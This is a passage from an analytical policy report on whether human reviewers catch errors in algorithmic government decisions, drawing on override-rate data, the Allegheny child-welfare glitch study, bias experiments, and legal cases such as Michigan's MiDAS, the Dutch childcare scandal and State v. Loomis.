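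The reply is right about fixed levels, but it doesn't address contexts that the military creates for itself. Suppose the ranking aid produces 300 possible targets an hour for one analyst, which gives her 12 seconds for each. The team could argue that the pace of battle allows only a quick glance, but the software sets that pace. Unlike the ship's crew, who can't control how many missiles the enemy fires, the Army could set the software to show only the 30 strongest candidates an hour, which would give her two minutes for each.

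JSP 936 would be much stronger if teams had to explain why more human involvement was impracticable, and whether the cause was the enemy, the technology or their own choice. At present they must state where people are involved and provide evidence that the arrangement follows the ministry's principles. A team could meet both duties with a 12-second review by an analyst, as long as it named the analyst and the commander and persuaded an approver that the remaining risk was acceptable. Under a requirement for "meaningful human control", someone would still have to decide whether 12 seconds was enough, but the team would at least have to argue about what the analyst could do in that time.

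## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Most human-authorization requirements assume that a reviewer will spot the bad outputs, correct them and leave the good ones alone. An analyst who has 12 seconds to look at each possible target, for example, is useful only if she notices when the software has mistaken a lorry for a rocket launcher. Green compared this assumption with the research and concluded that people can't reliably do what it requires. Evidence from one American child-welfare office is more encouraging, though it comes from unusually favourable conditions.

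### Green's challenge

Green collected 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by what they rely on. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten were about disputed risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

| What the policy relies on | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token human step is enough to avoid the rule |
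| Human discretion to overrule the software | 14 | People tend to overrule it in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

Catching the machine's errors is difficult partly because of the task itself. Agencies usually buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong. Green argues that this judgment is harder than making the prediction unaided.

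His other complaint is that oversight rules make bad tools acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is only useful if it can change some sentences, and in that case the court needed to know whether judges can tell a good score from a bad one.

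Blame for the machine's errors also shifts to its operators. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

### Trusting too much and too little

*Automation bias* produces two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, a caseworker misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. In a *commission error*, she follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for example by stopping a payment when the file shows that extra wages were back pay.

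The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, where people who have seen a tool fail start to ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks with a knowable answer, such as reading cockpit instruments, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do. A benefits agency has both kinds of task, such as checking whether wages were back pay and predicting whether a claimant will commit fraud next year.

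### When review adds errors

Whether review helps depends on three numbers:

- *e*, the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong
- *c*, the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns

Review reduces the total number of errors only if the errors it removes, **e × c**, outnumber the errors it adds, **(1 − e) × f**.

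Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations and 5 per cent are wrong. The reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors and overturns 2 per cent of the correct recommendations. She fixes 150 of the 500 errors but wrongly overturns 190 of the 9,500 correct recommendations, so the agency ends up with 540 errors, 40 more than without review. The next table shows the same reviewer working with better and worse tools.

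| Tool's error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 160 | 1,560 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |

The reviewer greatly improves the results of the less accurate tool but seriously worsens those of the more accurate one. If a tool has a 5 per cent error rate, she improves its results only if she overturns fewer than 1.6 per cent of its correct outputs. At a 1 per cent error rate, the limit is 0.3 per cent. A reviewer whose skill stays the same therefore becomes less useful as models improve, and eventually harmful.

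The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose the tool's 500 errors are all wrongful decisions to stop a benefit, and the reviewer corrects 150 of them but adds 190 errors that each continue a payment for an extra month. Most people would accept the higher total of 540 errors so that 150 families could keep their benefits. An agency should weight errors by the harm they do and disclose the weights.

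The reviewer in the example overrules 340 of 10,000 recommendations, or 3.4 per cent. That rate alone isn't enough to tell whether she is helping, because it includes both good corrections and bad ones. It does limit the share of errors she could be catching. If a tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a reviewer who overrules 1 per cent of its outputs can catch at most a fifth of its errors.

### How often officials overrule the software

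Advisers in Poland's employment service could override its automatic profiling of job seekers, but they did so rarely enough that the process was close to fully automated. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, cites a 2015 report which found that staff accepted 99.4 per cent of the profiles. They accepted some they knew were wrong, and the system recorded their overrides. Tarkowski's *Poland* likewise cites official data showing changes in under 1 per cent of cases. If 5 per cent of profiles were wrong, an override rate of 0.6 per cent means advisers corrected at most 12 per cent of the errors.

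Still, the figure may understate the clerks' influence. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas describes some clerks who treated the computer as the decision-maker, others who used the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some who adjusted it to what the job seeker wanted. Clerks collected many of the answers in an interview, so they could shape the result before the software calculated it.

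Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further abuse. The score determines her protection, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. Officers can raise the score, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. A decade later, officials gave the New York Times about the same figure for an investigation that appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

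Spain's Interior Ministry says that about 14 per cent of the women VioGén rated as low-risk reported further harm, or 1,400 in a group of 10,000. If officers raised the scores of 5 per cent of that group, or 500 women, they would miss 900 of the 1,400 even if they chose perfectly. The newspaper also reports that a judicial review examined 98 killings, and that VioGén had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. This shows that the errors can be fatal, but a sample of only deaths can't show how often low scores are wrong or whether officers would have judged better.

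An outside audit by the Spanish organisation Eticas, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, also found the 95 per cent figure. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, officers raised scores less often when they felt overworked. The ministry, which had refused Eticas access to its data, told elDiario.es that the audit lacked rigour because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments. That is a fair objection to the workload finding, but officials themselves have confirmed the override rate.

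Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, which predicts, among other things, whether a prisoner will reoffend. About 100 staff validate its results. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decisions match the algorithm's in at least 95 per cent of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). Official figures from 2014 showed that the tool flagged 77 per cent of those who went on to reoffend and cleared 57 per cent of those who didn't. About 82 per cent of its predictions of reoffending were wrong.

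Those figures imply that roughly 11 per cent of prisoners reoffended. Among 1,000 prisoners, the tool would then have misclassified about 410, while validators disagreed with it at most 50 times. But if a man with an 18 per cent chance of reoffending does not reoffend, that doesn't prove his "medium risk" label was a mistake. Validators also could not have known which 410 labels to change. Catalonia has also adjusted the cut-off points since 2014 to reduce false alarms. High agreement is therefore better evidence that review changes little than that reviewers are careless.

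Spain has another tool for decisions on temporary prison leave, which was right only 53 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the risk level, according to Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025). Even a mediocre reviewer could correct some of its errors if she was willing to disagree with it.

### The screeners who rejected faulty scores

The strongest field evidence on the other side comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to send someone to investigate a call about possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016 a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. When the score for the risk that a child would later be removed from home reached 18, the tool marked the call as a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's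 approval not to investigate.

A glitch then gave the tool wrong inputs, such as a zero where a family had a history with the authorities, so some calls got the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

- Workers investigated 66 per cent of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that the glitch had marked by mistake.
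- Among calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest.
- When they investigated calls in that range, more than half of the underrated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

The last result matters most because it suggests that workers were finding families who needed help rather than just disagreeing with the tool at random. They also took the tool into account, investigating more of the highest-risk calls and fewer of the low-risk ones after it was introduced.

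These workers rejected 43 per cent of the mistaken mandatory flags and about a third of mandatory flags overall. Rejecting a correctly calculated flag isn't necessarily an error, because a family's records may look alarming while the call itself makes clear that the child is safe. If every such rejection were counted as an error, the formula would wrongly imply that the workers' review helped only if the tool was wrong more than about two times in five. The study measured whether workers noticed miscalculated scores, which is easier to establish than whether they made the best decision for each child.

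De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well because they could still hear the allegation and open the original records, which contained the correct information, and because they had made these decisions before the tool existed. A new employee who has only worked with the score might do worse, but the study couldn't test that. Allegheny's workers declined about a third of the mandatory investigations even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, so paperwork alone probably doesn't explain why Polish advisers almost never disagreed.

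### What experiments find

Field studies rarely reveal the right answer in each case, so researchers also set up decisions where they control the advice. The largest recent one with professionals is by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes how it worked:

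1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return.
2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.
3. That summer, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one.

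In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, a generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the professionals using it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic. This did not change how often the professionals took the advice. They followed it in 55 per cent of cases whether or not it was biased, and the generic AI's biases carried over into their choices. A fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people also overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

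Tossing a coin would have matched the advice half the time, so 55 per cent agreement is far from blind obedience. Still, a small, consistent influence across thousands of choices was enough to change who got the job. The professionals earned more when the person they chose performed well, and the generic model was the more accurate of the two in testing, so they had a financial reason to accept its biases, as a manager with a target might. In follow-up interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice.

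In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc had already reported three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one of the two earlier experiments, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, but the civil servants were not. The researchers thought a recent scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more alert. If that's right, that alertness could fade as they forget the scandal.

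In the national security study *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If training has the same effect as the knowledge people already had, a one-hour introductory course could make a reviewer worse. The participants were members of the public, not officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) addresses this limitation by comparing the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy.

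The results look contradictory partly because studies make different comparisons. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and asked people to predict who would reoffend. Algorithmic support consistently made their predictions more accurate, according to the study's 2022 preprint. To justify an oversight rule, however, a study would have to show that the tool is more accurate with human review than alone, and this finding doesn't show that. Green accepts that advice can improve human predictions, but argues that people still usually depart from it at the wrong times. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) is more favourable to human judgment, citing Portela's work as evidence that these assessments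 are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured method and can still overrule the model.

The tools in these experiments gave a score, a label or a simple recommendation. The results are therefore an unreliable guide to how well reviewers catch errors from the language models that agencies now use, which can write a page of confident-sounding reasons for a wrong answer. Readers at two organisations missed the false references in Deloitte's report for the Australian government.

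### Which remedies work

A caseworker can record a preliminary decision before the software shows its recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people and software made together, and it is the most promising remedy he discusses. It also takes a lot of staff time, because the caseworker has to read every file properly. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 files take 2,500 hours. An agency that bought the tool to save those hours could use the method on a random tenth of cases and compare the results with the rest.

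In the studies Green reviews, explanations didn't help people make better use of a model's predictions, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. In one experiment, even explanations with no basis in how the algorithm worked led people to trust its recommendations more. Showing people a model's inner workings also made them worse at spotting its errors. Allegheny's tool gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought one might have exposed the glitch, but it might equally have discouraged workers from opening the original records. For the wages case, a link to the payslip is probably more useful than a paragraph about why the model flagged the case.

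**Training and warnings.** Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not make professionals less likely to follow the biased tool. This suggests that the requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias may do little to reduce it.

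Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues links time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance on the machine, and the Eticas audit suggests the same. Neither shows what workload limit would be enough to prevent it. An agency could test this by giving some reviewers 40 files a day and others 80, then checking the same number of decisions from each group for missed errors.

**Planted errors.** The Allegheny glitch was in effect an accidental test with planted errors. An auditor can run such a test deliberately by adding known errors to the queue, but it takes a fairly large number of them. If the reviewer in the earlier example catches 15 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 44 per cent. She needs 38 per cent to break even, so this result doesn't show whether her review removes more errors than it adds. If she catches 60 of 200, the range narrows to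 about 24 to 37 per cent, which is just below break-even and means her review is probably adding errors.

The agency also has to measure how many correct outputs the reviewer overrides. This takes less work than measuring the errors she misses, because the agency can recheck all 340 of her overrides and find the 190 that were wrong. The missed errors are spread among the 9,660 cases she accepted, and a random check of 1,000 of those cases would find about 36.

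**Second reviewers.** The effect depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose two people with the same skills work independently on the tool with a 5 per cent error rate:

| Rule | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| Either can overturn the output | 255 | 376 | 621 |
| Both must agree to overturn it | 45 | 4 | 459 |

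Requiring both reviewers to agree works better here because it removes nearly all the bad overrides, although it leaves most of the tool's errors in place. If missed errors are far more harmful than added ones, letting either reviewer overturn the output could work better. The actual effect would be smaller because real reviewers aren't independent: they see the same screen and may have the same manager. The table's figures are calculated, so an agency would still need to test the arrangement with its own staff.

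Some agencies require reviewers to justify an override in writing or get a supervisor's approval for it. Green lists both as practices that researchers should evaluate. These requirements may prevent careless overrides, but they also make agreeing with the machine the easiest choice. An agency could reduce that imbalance by asking reviewers for a short reason in a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

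### An institutional test

Green's remedy is to require agencies to justify a tool before they use it. An agency would first have to rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the software becomes. Green includes police facial recognition among these. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision requires individual judgment.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
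|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Algorithm mostly decides | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people and software to work together would then have to show by experiment that they do so successfully. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because this is quick and cheap, and then the staff who will use the tool. The agency would publish the results with its plan for monitoring overrides, and could not start using the tool until the public or an elected body approved. His model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. Federal and state agencies could use the public comment process they already follow for regulations.

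None of the 41 policies required a test of people and software together before deployment, so requiring one would be a large change. Such a test would also catch problems that an accuracy test misses, such as users overriding a good model in the wrong cases. The main weakness of Green's proposal is that it would leave the decision to people alone when the evidence is unclear, without requiring the same proof that they decide well. If caseworkers get 12 per cent of cases wrong unaided and 8 per cent wrong with the software, a two-year approval process also harms claimants, because more cases are decided wrongly in the meantime. A fairer test would compare the existing process, the software alone, and caseworkers using the software on the same set of old cases.

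Green also accepts that good oversight wouldn't answer every objection. A reviewer who caught every false match would make a face-recognition system more accurate, and perhaps harder to oppose, but wouldn't settle whether the police should be scanning crowds.

### If accuracy doesn't improve

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. A named official can explain a decision, answer to a court and hear an appeal. Those are good reasons to keep a person involved even if review doesn't reduce errors, and they might justify accepting a few more.

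But a reviewer can also make a decision harder to challenge. AlgorithmWatch reports that a Catalan prisoner would find it very difficult to appeal a RisCanvi score, because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told the site that Article 22 of the GDPR has "a big hole" for such cases. A prisoner may therefore have less protection when a validator agrees with the algorithm 95 per cent of the time than when the decision is openly automated. Accountability means little unless the official can explain the decision without citing the score and the managers who chose the tool have to answer for its performance.

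The argument from appeals is stronger, because people who know that a decision is wrong are more likely to object, so contested cases contain a higher share of errors. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people appeal and 100 of them are right. The same reviewer, who catches 30 per cent of errors and wrongly reverses 2 per cent of correct decisions, would fix 30 cases and spoil two. She would probably do better, because claimants can bring evidence the software never had, such as a payslip.

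Green objects that appeals burden people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. In this example, 400 of the 500 people with wrong decisions never appeal. Many Robodebt recipients similarly paid money they didn't owe. An agency could catch more errors by sending a reviewer the cases most likely to be wrong, such as those with conflicting wage records, without waiting for a complaint.

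## How courts and regulators enforce human review

Someone harmed by an automated decision can rarely win a case just by showing that no person reviewed it. Courts and regulators more often ask whether the agency had legal authority, gave fair notice and could prove its claim. The lack of human review may help show that the agency failed on one of these points, but it is a breach in itself only where a law specifically requires such review.

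### Routes open to the person harmed

Suppose the woman in the benefits example has lost her payments because software misread her wage records. Her options depend on where she lives.

| Route | What she must show | What she can get |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative appeal | The decision about her was wrong | Her payments back |
| Judicial review | The agency lacked the power, skipped a required step or acted unreasonably | A court cancels the decision or orders a new one |
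| Constitutional due process (US) | The government took something she had a right to without fair notice and a hearing | An order to change the procedure |
| Data-protection complaint (Europe) | The agency used her data unlawfully or broke the rules on automated decisions | An order to stop, or a fine |
| Damages | A legal wrong caused her loss, and no immunity protects the defendant | Money |

An appeal is usually the quickest way for a benefit recipient to challenge a decision to stop her payments, and she doesn't need to know that software was involved. But an appeal normally fixes only her own case, as the tribunal rulings on Robodebt showed. Judicial review can address the policy behind the decision, though the agency may then follow the correct procedure and stop her payments again.

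The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. For other benefits, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government. A person challenging a decision could argue that human review is one of those safeguards, but would need evidence that it reduces errors, and that evidence often isn't available.

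A regulator's fine doesn't compensate the person affected by a breach. In the EU, that person can sue separately if the breach caused them damage. In the United States, officials have *qualified immunity* from damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right, which usually means that an earlier case with similar facts went against the government.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan launched its Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to run unemployment benefits. The most detailed account of how it worked is in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, where the judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules:

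1. The software flagged a discrepancy between an employer's wage report and a claim.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper.
3. If the claimant didn't answer in time, it recorded intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.
4. It demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
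5. If nobody appealed within 30 days, it took the claimant's tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS had no way to assess. Patti Jo Cahoo said she never saw the questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account. A year later, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

Staff could also make these decisions, but they used the same rules as the software. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review each recommendation and to require a manager's approval when the examiner disagreed with the software. CSG also wanted to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". Reviewers working under those instructions might not have stopped many false accusations.

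### The error rate, with and without staff

The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided by itself and found a 93 per cent error rate, according to the Associated Press (2017). It then turned to about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872 (47.5 per cent), according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

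The error rate was therefore about half as high in cases with staff involvement, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 47.5 per cent is still very high. In 72 per cent of the reversals in the second group, the agency had spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread a year's wages over fortnights. The agency had to drop these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so a reversal didn't always mean that the claimant was innocent.

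The reviews covered about 40,000 people. The Ford School (2024), a public policy school at the University of Michigan, says about that many were wrongly accused. That figure is probably too high, because the agency confirmed more than half of the staff-involved cases it had reviewed by May 2017.

### When people returned

The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned its director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. In September the US Department of Labor told the director that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system", according to a later ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in the Cahoo case. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. In November the department formally found that the practice broke federal regulations.

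John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, which represented claimants, disputed that people were now making the decisions. He said in May 2016 that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases" (Michigan Public, 2016).

The computer's log could help settle such disputes. An agency witness said an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another claimant. But the log showed the word "batch", meaning an automatic step, beside changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

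The Michigan Legislature then changed the law. Under *HB4982*, as enacted in 2016, the agency can't base a fraud finding solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. An employee or agent must "examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was intentional. For benefit years from May 2017, the agency must also have weekly wage information before it finds fraud based on unreported earnings. The wage requirement probably prevents more of the old errors than the review requirement does, since an employee working from quarterly averages could make the same mistake as MiDAS.

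### How the Michigan lawsuits ended

The first major settlement came in the federal case *Zynda v. Arwood*. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to review old cases, send fraud decisions by post as well as email, and delay collection during appeals, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It later admitted he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can seek damages from the state for violations of Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another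 branch already provides an adequate remedy. The court assumed the claimants' allegations were true, and the state settled before a trial could test them.

A court gave final approval to the $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people shared it, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Michigan Public (2022) reported that many others got nothing because the state had first taken their money before a cut-off date.

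Cahoo and three other claimants had less success against individual officials. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit gave two agency supervisors qualified immunity. The four claimants' benefits had already ended when MiDAS accused them, and they could appeal before the state took any money. No earlier case clearly showed that this procedure was unconstitutional. The majority thought it made no sense to let a program judge intent, but wrote that "technology has nothing to do with it" and that it would have ruled the same way if staff had run the whole process. Judge Alice Batchelder dissented because she thought a jury should decide whether the notices were adequate.

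A separate case concerned the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's practice of collecting money before it had dealt with people's protests or appeals. The case led to a $55 million settlement, with a final approval hearing scheduled for March 2025, according to the agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a risk model with some self-learning elements to score applications for childcare benefit. Unlike MiDAS, it passed its results to officials, who investigated the parents with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that a parent's payments were suspended as soon as the parent was selected, and that reviewers received no information about why the model had given a high score.

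A reviewer could see the application but not what made it suspicious. Parents could not find out either, because the authorities consistently refused to explain their decisions. The rules were also so harsh that a missing signature on a childcare contract could cost a family all its past and future benefits. If the authorities labelled parents as fraudsters and demanded more than €3,000, they also recorded intent or gross negligence without checking, which stopped the parents from repaying in instalments.

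Explaining the scores might have helped reviewers notice that the model used nationality, but it would not have protected a parent with a missing signature from an official who applied the rules as written. Amnesty stresses that the model was only a small part of a scandal that also involved unjustified accusations, rigid laws and ignored warnings. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

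The Dutch data-protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for processing nationality data without a lawful basis. The tax authorities kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality until June 2020 and used applicants' nationality as an indicator in a risk model from March 2016 to October 2018. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the algorithm violated the right to non-discrimination, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

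In April 2022 the regulator added a €3.7 million fine over a fraud blacklist. Neither this fine nor the earlier one was for a lack of human review. According to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, the list had no statutory basis, poor security and many incorrect entries. It contained at least 244,273 people, so the fine came to about €15 per person, though none of the money went to them.

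A Dutch court had already stopped another system, SyRI, which combined government records to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system was too opaque to check and its safeguards were inadequate. The court didn't decide whether a SyRI risk report was a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the privacy ruling made that unnecessary.

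### Teachers, disability budgets and a prison sentence

The Houston school district used secret software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. The district could end a teacher's contract partly because of a low score from the software. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He didn't think SAS had to reveal its trade secrets, but he thought the district might have to stop using scores that nobody could verify. The district settled and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers.

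Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state initially refused to disclose the formula. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge held in 2016 that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process because it rested on flawed data and the state didn't test it regularly. People could appeal to a hearing officer, but appeals didn't fix the formula's flaws. In a settlement, Idaho agreed to develop a new method.

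In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged the use of the COMPAS risk score in his sentencing and lost. He argued that he couldn't examine the secret method, that the score described groups instead of him, and that it took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court left the sentence to the judge's discretion and required, among other limits, a written warning about the tool's secrecy and its possible bias against minority offenders. A warning is a weak remedy because a judge can read it and still give the score too much weight.

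### Rulings and penalties since 2025

The largest recent result is the A$475 million Robodebt settlement, which a judge approved in June 2026. Like the Michigan settlements, it compensated people without a trial on whether officials had broken the law.

The most direct recent action on human review is a request, rather than a penalty, from the Dutch regulator. In 2024 the finance ministry asked the regulator how Article 22 applies to software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checks, and the regulator replied in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). In August 2025 the regulator "urgently" asked the tax office for a plan to test its selection tools against that article and other rules, in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025). The plan arrived by the 1 December deadline,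 according to the regulator's February assessment, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

This could matter more than another fine, because it covers tools still in use and doesn't depend on a taxpayer discovering them. But it came more than seven years after the GDPR began to apply. There appears to be no public record of a large fine from 2025 or 2026 against a public agency specifically for lacking human review.

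### Why memoranda and defence directives seldom reach a court

If a US federal agency ignored the human-oversight practice in M-25-21, the woman in the benefits example couldn't sue for breach of the memorandum, which disclaims any enforceable rights. She would have to rely on benefits law or the constitution, as the Michigan claimants did.

She would also have to suspect that AI was involved, and M-25-21 doesn't require the agency to tell her. Britain has a similar problem. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told Computer Weekly that the welfare department was "hiding behind a wall of secrecy" about its automated tools. Without that information, a claimant can still argue that a decision was wrong, but can't argue that an official approved it without reviewing it.

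Secrecy is a much greater obstacle in national security. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Someone whom a classified model wrongly flagged as a terrorist would face the same difficulty. Even if they learned of the error, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold the evidence.

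When a case involves weapons, judges may refuse to consider whether an officer exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a case brought on behalf of two men killed by a drone strike in Yemen, ruling that judging the strike was a matter for the president and Congress. A family that blamed an autonomous weapon would probably have its case dismissed for the same reason. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did reach the courts, but Anthropic is a company and knew exactly what the government had done to it.

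### Did the missing human decide these cases?

| Case | What people did | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS (*Bauserman*) | Little or nothing in many cases | The state allegedly took money without fair notice and a hearing |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials reviewed high scores | Unlawful use of nationality data |
| SyRI | Officials could investigate the people it flagged | An opaque system with weak safeguards |
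| Houston | District officials ended contracts | Teachers couldn't check their scores |
| Idaho | Hearing officers heard appeals | An unreliable formula |
| *Loomis* | A judge set the sentence | The judge kept the power to disregard the score |

In most of these cases, the government lost or had to settle even though people were involved. In *Loomis*, the government won mainly because a human made the decision. Having a person in the process therefore seems to help an agency defend itself more often than lacking one helps a claimant win.

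Human review is still relevant to due process. A hearing held before the state takes someone's money is a form of human review, since an official has to listen to the claimant's evidence. If Michigan had held one for Bauserman, it might have discovered its mistake before taking his refund instead of more than three months afterwards.

The lack of a human reviewer matters most when a rule expressly requires one. The US Department of Labor told Michigan that it needed one, Article 22 requires one for the decisions it covers, and Michigan's statute now requires one for unemployment fraud. A claimant could prove a breach with a log that shows only "batch" steps in the middle of the night. If the log shows that an employee approved 200 findings in an hour, the claimant would have to persuade a judge that 18 seconds per finding isn't long enough to "examine the facts".
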